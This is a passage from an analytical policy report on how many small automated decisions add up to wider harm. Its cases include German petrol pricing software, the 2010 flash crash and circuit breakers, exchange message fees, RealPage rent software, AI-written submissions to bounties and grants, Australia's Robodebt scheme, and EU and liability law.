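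Spiro also compared the kinds of question that people and models got wrong. On questions resolved before ChatGPT, both overestimated the likelihood of technology events by about 25 percentage points, and their biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87. For questions resolved later, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from people, which is plausible because they learned from human writing, but the numbers add little support. Some topics had only six or eight later questions, and chance could easily have produced the change. Spiro also lists only one figure per topic for the models' bias, and about three quarters of the questions in that analysis date from the earlier period, so the models' errors would resemble the earlier human ones partly because both depend on the same outcomes.

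None of these studies follows real people through several real decisions. Their results make it likely that different models make some of the same mistakes, but measuring the harm would require records on the same applicants from many lenders or employers.

### Work that someone else has to read

Automated writing takes little effort to produce, but people still have to spend time reading it. It also means that readers can no longer take a careful text as proof that its author put effort into it.

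Galdin and Silbert studied this loss of information in *Making Talk Cheap*, using applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications. Afterwards they were not, presumably because anyone could produce one in seconds.

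Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These predictions depend on how well the model infers ability from earlier applications. The fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes directly from the data, though other market changes over the same period could have contributed to it.

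This comes closer than the petrol study to a loss for the group as a whole. Each applicant gains by using the tool, whatever the others do, but together they destroy information that helped employers and able workers find each other. But applicants also save the hours they used to spend on letters. If 40 people each spent half an hour applying for a job, the old signal took 20 hours of work for a single hire. The loss might also be temporary, if employers find a signal that takes less work, such as a short paid test.

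In software, He and colleagues (2026) and Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that code output is growing faster than review or releases. A team with 50 hours a week for review can spend half an hour on each of 100 changes. If AI doubles the number of changes, the team must either cut each review to 15 minutes or leave half the changes waiting. Counting the extra code as output would overstate the benefit, since users gain nothing from a change until someone releases it.

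Whether the burden of review is an externality depends on who pays the reviewers. A company that employs both the programmers and the reviewers bears the whole cost, so it has an incentive to hire more reviewers or accept fewer changes. In an open-source project, strangers can submit code and leave unpaid volunteers to review it. A gap between code and releases is not enough to distinguish these cases, and it may not indicate harm, since programmers may be spending the extra effort on tests, experiments or repairs that rarely lead to a separate release.

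### Scientists who gain while topics narrow

Scientific papers are public, so researchers can compare what individual scientists gain from using AI with what happens to the whole field. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes this comparison across 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent with AI adoption, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less.

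This has the form of a social dilemma. A young scientist benefits from choosing a question with plenty of data, because AI works best there, but if everyone does so, harder questions go unstudied. The paper covers several decades, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning rather than chatbots that draft text.

The gains for individual scientists who use AI are probably exaggerated. Well-funded and ambitious scientists are more likely to take up a new method, and they would have published more anyway. The way researchers identify AI users can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a classifier labels 10 per cent of papers as AI-assisted at random, and a scientist counts as a user after one such paper. Someone with two papers has a 19 per cent chance of counting as a user, and someone with twenty has an 88 per cent chance. Users would then have far more papers on average than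 non-users, even if AI had no effect on productivity.

A similar problem affects studies that follow the same scientist over time. Scientists are more likely to get their first label in a month when they publish a lot, and by definition none of their earlier papers had one. Their output can then appear to rise with adoption even if only the chance of detection has changed.

The narrowing is harder to explain this way, because it concerns which topics papers cover, not how many papers each person writes. Selection could still explain it if AI papers cluster around topics that suit the method while other scientists continue to work on everything else. Science as a whole would then be no narrower. To show harm, a study would have to find that neglected topics lost people or funding as AI spread in related topics, and that the lost work would have been worth more than what replaced it.

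### Why the effects come to light late

A firm's own records usually show only how a decision affected the firm. A petrol station owner sees margins rise and has no reason to ask why. A lender knows which applicants it refused, but not whether other lenders refused them too. An employer may notice that cover letters have become less useful, but it cannot see which good applicants other employers overlooked.

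The strength of the evidence depends largely on who held the data. The petrol study was possible because a law required every station to report its prices. Galdin and Silbert could use a website's records of all its employers and applicants. No comparable source covers people whom every lender or employer refuses, so research on shared errors has had to rely on test questions and forecasts.

Even with good price data, the petrol researchers had to guess which stations had adopted pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. The software spread in 2017, and the main rise in margins took about another year. The first version of the petrol study appeared in 2020, and a journal published it in 2024. An authority that waited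 for the published version would have acted seven years after stations began to adopt the software.

Waiting to study a tool can also leave researchers without a comparison group. In 2018 most German stations still showed no sign of using the software, so researchers could compare markets with no adopters, one adopter and two. Once nearly every firm in an industry uses similar tools, researchers have few non-users from which to estimate what would have happened without the tools.

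Lenders are unlikely to pool their refusals voluntarily, because the records might embarrass them or reveal their methods to competitors. A regulator could require lenders to report refusals and the software behind them, much as petrol stations report prices, and let researchers match the records under strict privacy rules. Competitors would not see the reports, which would avoid the drawback of the petrol rule. Reporting would need to start before most lenders had adopted the same tools.

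## Cases in which the cost of automated actions was changed

Matching records across lenders would show how often they all reject a creditworthy applicant, but not which rule would prevent it. Evidence on rules comes from cases in which someone changed the cost of an automated action. Stock markets have the most cases, because exchanges record every order. The cases from renting, research funding and welfare are closer to everyday life, but the measurements are much weaker.

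### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 pm on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect shares it already owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, give this account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the accounts that traded the contract.

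A program that sells in proportion to trading volume can speed up its own selling. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target might be 900 a minute. If fast traders buy those 900 and trade them among themselves until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the target doubles to 1,800, even though no new investor has arrived to hold the contracts.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, about a sixth of what the program sold. The rest had to go to longer-term buyers and to traders who bought futures and sold the matching shares, and those share sales carried the fall into the stock market. By 2.45 pm, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

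No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The fastest traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way as on the previous three days, but the pattern changed for slower market makers. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

Much of the cost fell on people who had no part in the futures sale. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops to a chosen price. When those orders reached the market, hardly anyone was buying. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values a few minutes earlier.

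According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, the exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only those at least 60 per cent away from a reference price. If a share's reference price was 40 dollars, an investor who sold it at 15 got it back, while one who sold it at 17 lost 23 dollars and the buyer kept the share. The fund company received poor prices for its own contracts, but no rule required it to pay for other investors' losses.

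### Stopping the market for a while

The fall in the futures market ended with a circuit breaker, a rule that temporarily halts automated activity when a measurement passes a set limit. The Chicago exchange's system paused trading for five seconds when waiting stop orders could have moved the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not complete a trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3.08 pm. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single event can't prove it.

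The circuit breaker for the whole US stock market did not halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and would not have done so even if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10 per cent. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) explains that a 10 per cent drop halted trading for an hour before 2 pm and for half an hour between 2 pm and 2.30 pm, but not at all after that, and the crash began at 2.32 pm.

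In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, all markets stopped trading it for at least five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee supported the change but pointed out that one mistaken trade could set off a pause and still go through, and that the pause continued even if willing buyers returned after ten seconds. It recommended adding price bands, which block trades outside a range but let trading continue inside it. Exchanges began introducing the bands in 2013.

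The committee also suggested shorter market-wide halts that would be based on the S&P 500 and could be triggered until later in the day. The revised rule follows this advice closely, stopping trading for 15 minutes when the index falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and closing the market for the day at 20 per cent.

That rule was first triggered in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic drove the index down 7 per cent and halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index never reached the 13 per cent limit, though it closed 12 per cent down on the 16th. On three of the four days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A pause gives buyers time to notice that a price is wrong, but it can do little when investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less. A working group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the four days concluded that the halts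 had calmed trading and that investors had not rushed to sell before the limit.

The main effect of a trading rule that China introduced in January 2016 may have been a rush to sell before trading stopped. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index of large shares fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the market opened at 9.30 am, halted at 9.42, reopened at 9.57 and closed for the day two minutes later. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

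An investor who expects the market to close has a reason to sell at once, even if they would otherwise have waited. The distance between the two limits probably matters a great deal. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the Chinese market until the next day, whereas in the US a further fall of 6 points would halt trading for another 15 minutes. Share prices in China were already falling for other reasons, so the rule was not the only cause, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without it.

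Halts on single shares can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. An index fund is hard to price when trading in many of the shares it holds has stopped, so some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

### Charging for orders

A halt takes effect only after prices have moved, which was also its weakness in Kohli's simulation of AI advisers. A charge on orders applies in ordinary trading too. In 2012 the stock exchanges in Oslo and Milan introduced fees to discourage excessive orders, and Canada's market regulator began charging trading firms for every message they sent. Fast traders send an exchange many messages to place, change and cancel orders, but few lead to a trade. The exchange has to process every message, and other traders have to buy faster equipment to keep up. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp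 and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare this to road congestion, where a toll encourages drivers to take account of the delay they cause.

The table compares the three charges. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which a person pays to trade immediately. Depth is the amount traders offer to buy or sell near those prices.

| | Norway | Canada | Italy |
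|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2012 | April 2012 | April 2012 |
| Charge | 0.05 kroner per message above 70 per executed order | About 0.022 cents per message | 1 to 2.5 euro cents per order above 100 per trade, up to 1,000 euros a day |
| Calculated | Monthly | Monthly | Daily |
| Main exemptions | Orders left for over a second; changes that improve the price or amount | None | None |
| Order traffic | Lower among the heaviest users | Down about 30% | Fell to 10 or fewer orders per trade |
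| Spreads | No significant change | Up 9% | No significant change |
| Other effects | None significant | Costs rose for small trades and fell for very large ones | Depth down 20–30%; trades moved prices about 45% more |

Italy's regulator wanted to curb fast traders because it believed they could create a misleading picture of supply and demand. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from other euro countries for two months before and after a new fee took effect. Turnover in the Italian shares fell by about 10 per cent. Depth also fell, and it did not reappear on rival exchanges, where the fee did not apply. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the study as finding a 15 per cent rise in spreads, but the version accepted for publication reports no significant rise.

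Firms responded more strongly to the Italian fee than its size explains. A firm with 100 trades and 30,000 orders in a day would have paid 200 euros. Once a firm reached the daily limit of 1,000 euros, further orders cost nothing extra, so the fee gave the heaviest users the least reason to hold back an additional order. Orders per trade still dropped from a daily average of between 30 and 200 to 10 or fewer, and the fee raised almost no money. Only a handful of firms had been above the threshold. Friederich and Payne suspect that those firms feared something worse from the regulator if they carried on. If so, the drop reflects that fear as well as the fee.

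In Canada the charge had a different purpose, which was to recover the cost of the market regulator's surveillance. From April 2012 the regulator billed firms for messages as well as trades. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that message traffic fell and spreads rose. It cites a briefing note by CIBC, a large Canadian broker, that put the charge in April 2012 at about 0.022 cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade. An exchange typically paid a trader about 63 cents for supplying a 200-share order that someone else accepted. A firm that sent 100 messages for each such order would have paid about 2 cents for them, and one that sent 1,000 would have paid about 22 cents, roughly a third of what the exchange paid it.

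Firms did not know these rates in advance. After each month, the regulator divided its costs among them by their share of the traffic, so a firm had to guess how many messages everyone else would send. Part of the initial drop may therefore have happened because firms were cautious about an unknown bill.

### Why a charge per message can reduce useful activity

A market maker offers to both buy and sell the same share, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01, and then news raises the share's value to $10.10. If the firm doesn't change its offer in time, a faster trader buys at $10.01 and the firm loses 9 cents a share, several times the 2 cents it hoped to earn. To avoid such losses, it changes its prices constantly, which takes a great many messages.

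If each quote change costs money, a market maker will update its quotes less often and trade at outdated prices more often. It can make up for this by widening its spread or offering fewer shares. Spreads widened in Canada, and depth fell in Italy. A Swedish study that Friederich and Payne cite found that market makers were responsible for more than 80 per cent of all orders from high-frequency traders. A flat charge on messages therefore falls mainly on the firms that make it easy for others to trade, even if it is aimed at the minority who flood the exchange to confuse their rivals.

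Small investors in Canada bore some of the cost of the change. According to *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019), a 2013 draft by Malinova and colleagues found no change in what these investors paid to trade immediately, but a later version found a significant increase of 0.009 per cent of the value of a trade. That is 90 cents on a trade of 10,000 dollars, which one investor would hardly notice but which is repeated across a whole market.

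The charge benefited the largest investors. A pension fund that buys millions of dollars of a share splits the purchase into many small orders, and fast traders can detect the pattern and buy ahead of it. Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million large trades and found that the charge raised the fixed cost of these trades by about 0.03 per cent but reduced their effect on the price by about 15 per cent. Small orders hardly move the price, so the charge mostly just made them more expensive. The two effects cancelled out for trades of about 2 million dollars. Investors whose past trades had been the most profitable gained most, as their effect on prices fell by 28 per cent. If these investors had been doing useful research, the charge may have made research more worthwhile, a benefit that average spreads don't measure.

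The Oslo exchange designed its fee to spare market makers. When a share's price rises, a market maker raises both its buying price and its selling price. The higher buying price doesn't count towards the fee because it is an improvement for other traders, so only about half of a market maker's changes count. Orders that stay in place for more than a second are also exempt. Traders who post orders and withdraw them within a fraction of a second get neither exemption.

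Jørgensen and colleagues credit this design for the lack of harm in Norway. They may be right, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle it. In the more precise of their two comparisons between shares with heavy and light order traffic, the 95 per cent range, calculated from the published standard error, includes a widening of the spread by 0.25 percentage points. That would be a 9 per cent rise relative to the average spread of 2.8 per cent, as large as the rise in Canada. In a separate comparison, Oslo's spreads narrowed slightly relative to those on rival exchanges, which is more encouraging.

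The effect of the Norwegian fee is also uncertain. Traders who had sent more than 50 messages per trade in a share in May 2012 sent on average 36 per cent fewer per trade in September. But traders selected for an unusually high month tend to send fewer messages per trade later, even without a fee. Across the exchange, messages per trade had already fallen from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, and were 16.7 afterwards. Most of the earlier fall came before the exchange announced the fee.

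### Software that recommends rents

Exchanges can charge trading fees on activity they can count. In rented housing, however, the suspected harm came from the information used to make each decision. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to large US landlords. In an August 2024 lawsuit, the US Department of Justice and several states alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases, including the rents tenants actually paid, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the software could also accept recommendations automatically. RealPage denied breaking the law.

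Any cost fell on tenants, who could not see it because they knew the rent on offer but not what it would have been if nearby landlords had set theirs separately. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through rent-setting software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at about $70, or $3.8 billion a year in total. The gap between the estimates shows how heavily they depend on assumptions about what landlords would otherwise have charged.

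Some of the software's effect is legitimate. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who used it adjusted rents faster to local conditions, cutting them in weak markets and raising them in strong ones. Lower rents in a weak market fill flats that would otherwise stand empty. A tax on every use of the software would discourage these adjustments too, much as a flat message fee discourages market makers.

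The settlement that the Department of Justice and RealPage proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend rents unless the data are at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

Landlords find it harder to keep rents high together when their pricing software uses old data. When two rival German petrol stations both used pricing software, they followed each other's price cuts within minutes, which made undercutting pointless. By contrast, a landlord who lowers the rent on 20 empty flats could fill them long before the signed leases appeared in a rival's software. But rivals can still see advertised rents, so the delay may change little in towns where landlords advertise accurately.

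New York went further in October 2025 with a law against software that coordinates rents among landlords. The law took effect that December, and RealPage challenged it in federal court on free-speech grounds. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software for any product, but applies when firms use a shared algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade or when someone pressures a firm to adopt the algorithm's prices. Neither law would easily apply to separate programs that learn to avoid undercutting each other, as the sellers in Lee's simulated markets did.

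The two rent estimates describe the software before these changes, so they cannot show whether the remedies lowered rents. A fair test would compare buildings that had used RealPage with similar nearby buildings that had not, before and after the data restriction. Citywide rents could fall for other reasons, such as new construction.

### Bounties, caps and submission fees

Automated writing shifts work from the writer to the reader, and some institutions have responded by changing the terms on which they accept it. One of the smallest is the team behind curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 it paid people who found security flaws in the program. By July 2025, lead developer Daniel Stenberg reported that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk and only about one in twenty described a genuine flaw. Each report took three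 or four team members half an hour or more.

Three people each spent half an hour on a report, so the Curl team spent about 30 hours for every genuine flaw. The senders did almost none of this work. If a bounty is 1,000 dollars and an AI-written report has a 5 per cent chance of being right, sending it is worth 50 dollars on average and takes a few minutes. Curl ended the payments at the end of January 2026. This removed the incentive, but it also removed the reward for skilled researchers, who had found more than 80 real flaws over the years for about 100,000 dollars in total.

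A deposit might have been better targeted. In the same example, if senders lost a 53-dollar deposit for each false report, junk reports would no longer be worth sending. A careful researcher who is right 80 per cent of the time would still earn about 790 dollars per report on average. However, someone has to decide which reports were false and handle the deposits, and a student in a poor country may not have 53 dollars to risk. For a volunteer project, it is much less work to stop paying for reports.

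Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has set a quota of six applications a year for each scientist and refused applications that AI has substantially written. When it announced these rules, the NIH described scientists who had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, some of them probably with AI. Reviewers, who are mostly other scientists, had to do the extra work.

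The cap stops extreme cases but does little to limit general growth in applications. Only about 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If 100 scientists each submit two applications a year and AI makes writing them easy, the total could still triple from 200 to 600 under a cap of six. The cap also treats careful and careless applications the same. A scientist who has reached the limit can ask a colleague to lead the next project, though this takes more trouble than opening a second account on a website.

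Computer science conferences have tried both caps and fees on submissions. The computer vision conference CVPR limited each author to 25 papers in 2025, which is high enough to affect only a few people. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, introduced a fee of 100 dollars per paper but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission. A group that sends 20 overlapping papers therefore pays 2,000 dollars. If three reviewers spend four hours each on a paper, the fee comes to about 8 dollars per hour of their time. This is well below the harm a submission causes, but it would still deter people who submit papers with little hope of success.

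None of these policies had a comparison group. A fall in submissions after a fee was introduced could mean that authors stopped submitting weak papers, that they moved to another conference or that able authors who couldn't afford the fee gave up. To distinguish between these explanations, organisers would have to publish how many submissions they received, how reviewers scored them and where the missing authors went.

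### Robodebt

Governments can also issue automated claims faster than people can answer them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Averages misrepresent anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits. Casual workers and students, who often move in and out of work, were especially likely to face false debts.

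Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials checked discrepancies between tax records and the income welfare recipients had reported, and asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency left it to recipients to find old payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't respond, it averaged their annual income across the year and treated the result as correct. The agency had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and at the scheme's height it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

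The agency had strong reasons to keep sending the debt notices. The government's 2015 budget counted on savings of about 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, and every debt raised moved the agency closer to that figure. A false claim cost the agency almost nothing unless the recipient managed to disprove it. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

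Courts, not the agency's own checks, ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully raise a debt from averaged income alone. The court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,100 dollars each, and had collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid this money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme had cost the government roughly 565 million dollars more than it saved.

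The repayments returned much of the money to recipients, but they came years after the letters and from the public budget. An official who met a savings target in 2017 had no reason to worry about a settlement in 2020. The agency would have found it harder to ignore an immediate payment from its own budget to the recipient for each false claim. If a correct claim brings in 2,000 dollars and a false one costs 500, the agency loses money on any group of claims in which fewer than one in five are correct. The agency might deny its mistakes, so someone independent would have to decide which claims were false.

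A simpler rule would have required the agency to prove each debt before asking for the money. That would have restored the labour the scheme was meant to save, and much of the saving existed only because recipients did the work instead.

### Prices, quotas, halts and bans

The cases differ too much in setting for anyone to rank the instruments by effectiveness, but they show how each instrument tends to go wrong.

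| Instrument | Speed | Ways around it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Days to months, once billing exists | Move to a venue that doesn't charge; pad the number of trades | Deters useful actions if the charge follows volume instead of harm |
| Quota | Immediate from the start date | Use other people's names or accounts | Blocks good actions above the limit and allows bad ones below it |
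| Halt | Seconds | Act before the limit; trade elsewhere | Traps people who need to act, and can cause a rush |
| Ban | Months or years, with lawsuits | Redesign the product to fall outside the definition | Loses the benefits along with the harm |

The speed of a control matters most where automated systems react to each other. A fee billed monthly could not have stopped a crash that took 13 minutes, and a five-second pause does not correct rents that are 25 dollars a month too high. A market can use both, charging a small fee in ordinary times and halting trading in emergencies. Regulators' current plans for AI trading still rely on both.

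How easily people can evade these measures depends largely on who controls the point through which their actions must pass. Traders in Oslo could have moved to rival exchanges, but Jørgensen and colleagues found no sign that the Oslo exchange lost its importance in setting prices. A scientist who wants NIH money has no equivalent agency to turn to. AI agents that set prices on their owners' websites pass through no such point, so an authority would first have to create one, for instance by requiring firms to register the software.

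A price also has to be charged on something that can be counted, and the easiest thing to count is rarely the harm itself. Exchanges can count messages, conferences can count papers, and a welfare agency can count debts. The Norwegian exemptions show that a price can track harm more closely, without measuring it exactly, by leaving out the actions most likely to help other people. A conference could similarly refund the fee for any paper that reviewers consider a serious attempt, even if they reject it.

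## What laws, supervisors and expert surveys say about accumulated effects

An authority can charge for or limit automated actions only if the law lets it treat them as a problem. Rules on automated decisions generally apply when one decision or one system is likely to do serious harm, so a system that does little harm each time usually falls outside them, however many decisions it makes. The new state laws on rent-setting software are among the few exceptions.

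### Rules that examine one system or one decision

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Software that prices petrol, picks a freight carrier or drafts planning objections is not on the list, so these duties do not apply to it.

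Article 6(3) also exempts some systems used for the listed purposes if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Typical examples sort incoming documents or detect duplicate applications. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies and must keep a written assessment for the authorities.

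Suppose a program that looks for duplicates wrongly discards one application in 1,000. An office that receives 2,000 applications a year loses two of them and may never notice. If offices across Europe run the program on 5 million applications, 5,000 people lose theirs. None of the exemption's four conditions depends on how many offices use the program. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Amendments in force since July 2026 kept the exemption and postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

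The Act also regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The July amendments did not change this definition. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pricing programs in Calvano's experiments need a tiny fraction of that, so a whole industry could run them without creating a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The European Commission can add less powerful models to the class, partly on the basis of how many businesses use them, but it has to add them one at a time. It therefore has no single model to add when the harm comes from many modest programs reacting to each other.

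Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines for this reporting because they assume that one system causes one event. It recommends that the guidelines cover harm that builds up or arises between systems, and that they give researchers, users and whistleblowers a way to report it. Its examples include German petrol prices and the 2010 flash crash.

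Broader guidelines would not cover the petrol pricing or share trading examples, because neither is on the Act's high-risk list. A higher petrol price is also not a serious incident, a term the Act limits to harms such as death, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission can use the guidelines only to interpret the Act, although the critics describe them as legally binding, so covering these examples would require new legislation. The critics have a stronger case on high-risk systems that interact, because the Act includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and the guidelines could explain how this applies when several systems contribute. The critics were writing in January 2026, when the reporting duty was due to start that August. Since the duty concerns only high-risk systems, the postponement probably leaves little to report before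 December 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. This threshold applies to each decision separately. A refused loan can meet it, but a price that is 2 cents too high does not, even for someone who pays a hundred such prices a month.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score, and it would not disclose the weight it gave each factor. SCHUFA argued that lenders make the decisions and it only supplies information. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe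 her an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling helps with shared tools, since an authority can deal with one scoring agency instead of hundreds of lenders. But it joins two steps in one person's case and does not add up effects on different people, so each applicant still has to show a significant effect of their own.

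### Laws that add effects together

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to consider accumulated effects. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create for elections, mental health, fundamental rights and other public interests. One recommended video about dieting may harm nobody, but a platform has to consider what happens when its software recommends thousands of them to teenagers. Companies must also reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

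Each platform assesses only its own service. If five platforms steer the same teenagers towards dieting videos, none of them has to assess the combined effect. Ten services with 40 million users each would not have to do an assessment at all.

Environmental law considers the combined effects of projects that belong to different owners. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities must examine any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". US regulations from 1978 also covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions", until the White House withdrew them in 2025.

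In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting projects from environmental assessment based on size alone. Peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only if it covered 50 hectares or more. Small-scale extraction had become mechanised and Ireland was losing its bogs, yet no peat project had ever been assessed. The Court accepted that countries may set size limits, as long as the limits don't exempt a whole class of projects regardless of their combined effect.

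A similar rule for AI could require a regulator to assess a new hiring tool together with the tools that other employers already use. Environmental authorities can use a protected site's boundary to decide which projects to add together, and they learn about each project before it starts because developers usually need a permit. But nobody needs a permit to switch on a pricing program, and it is less obvious whether to add up its effects over a town, an industry or a country.

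### Suing many contributors

People harmed by an accumulation of small decisions could try to sue, but courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If 1,000 firms each send one automated letter on the same day to an appeals office that can handle 600, the office breaks down. It would still have received 999 letters if any one firm had sent nothing, so every firm can truthfully say that it made no difference. In other cases, the victim can show that each defendant caused some harm, but each claim is too small to pursue. If each of a thousand users costs someone 0.2 cents a day, each owes that person 73 cents a year.

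The Supreme Court of California addressed a related problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell claimed that DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage, had given her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not prove whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills caused.

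In Sindell's case, one company had presumably caused the whole injury, but nobody knew which. Everyone may know who sent the automated letters, but no sender caused the breakdown alone. A court could still divide the damages by each firm's share of the letters, but it would first have to accept that a firm can be liable for a harm that would have happened without it. A German appeal court came close to accepting this in 2025. A Peruvian farmer had asked the energy company RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial flood, in line with its estimated share of industrial emissions. The court dismissed his claim because the risk to his house was too low, but held that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share.

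Market share was a good measure of harm for DES because the pills were interchangeable. Two lenders' tools may make the same number of decisions but do very different amounts of damage. Dividing the bill by volume also deters too little if each extra action does more harm than the last. If n letters a day cause delays worth n²/1,000 euros, then 1,000 letters cause 1,000 euros of harm and senders pay 1 euro per letter. But one more letter would add about 2 euros of harm, which is what a corrective tax would charge.

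The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, make some claims easier. They treat software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. When judging whether a product was defective, the court also considers how other connected products could foreseeably affect it. The new rules also remove the old 500-euro minimum for property damage.

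The new rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They do not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or loss of privacy on their own, so a tenant who pays too much rent or an applicant whom every lender refuses would have no claim. People harmed by a product that was not defective would have no claim either. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a separate proposal that would have made causation easier to prove in claims based on careless use of AI.

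### What insurers do about shared failures

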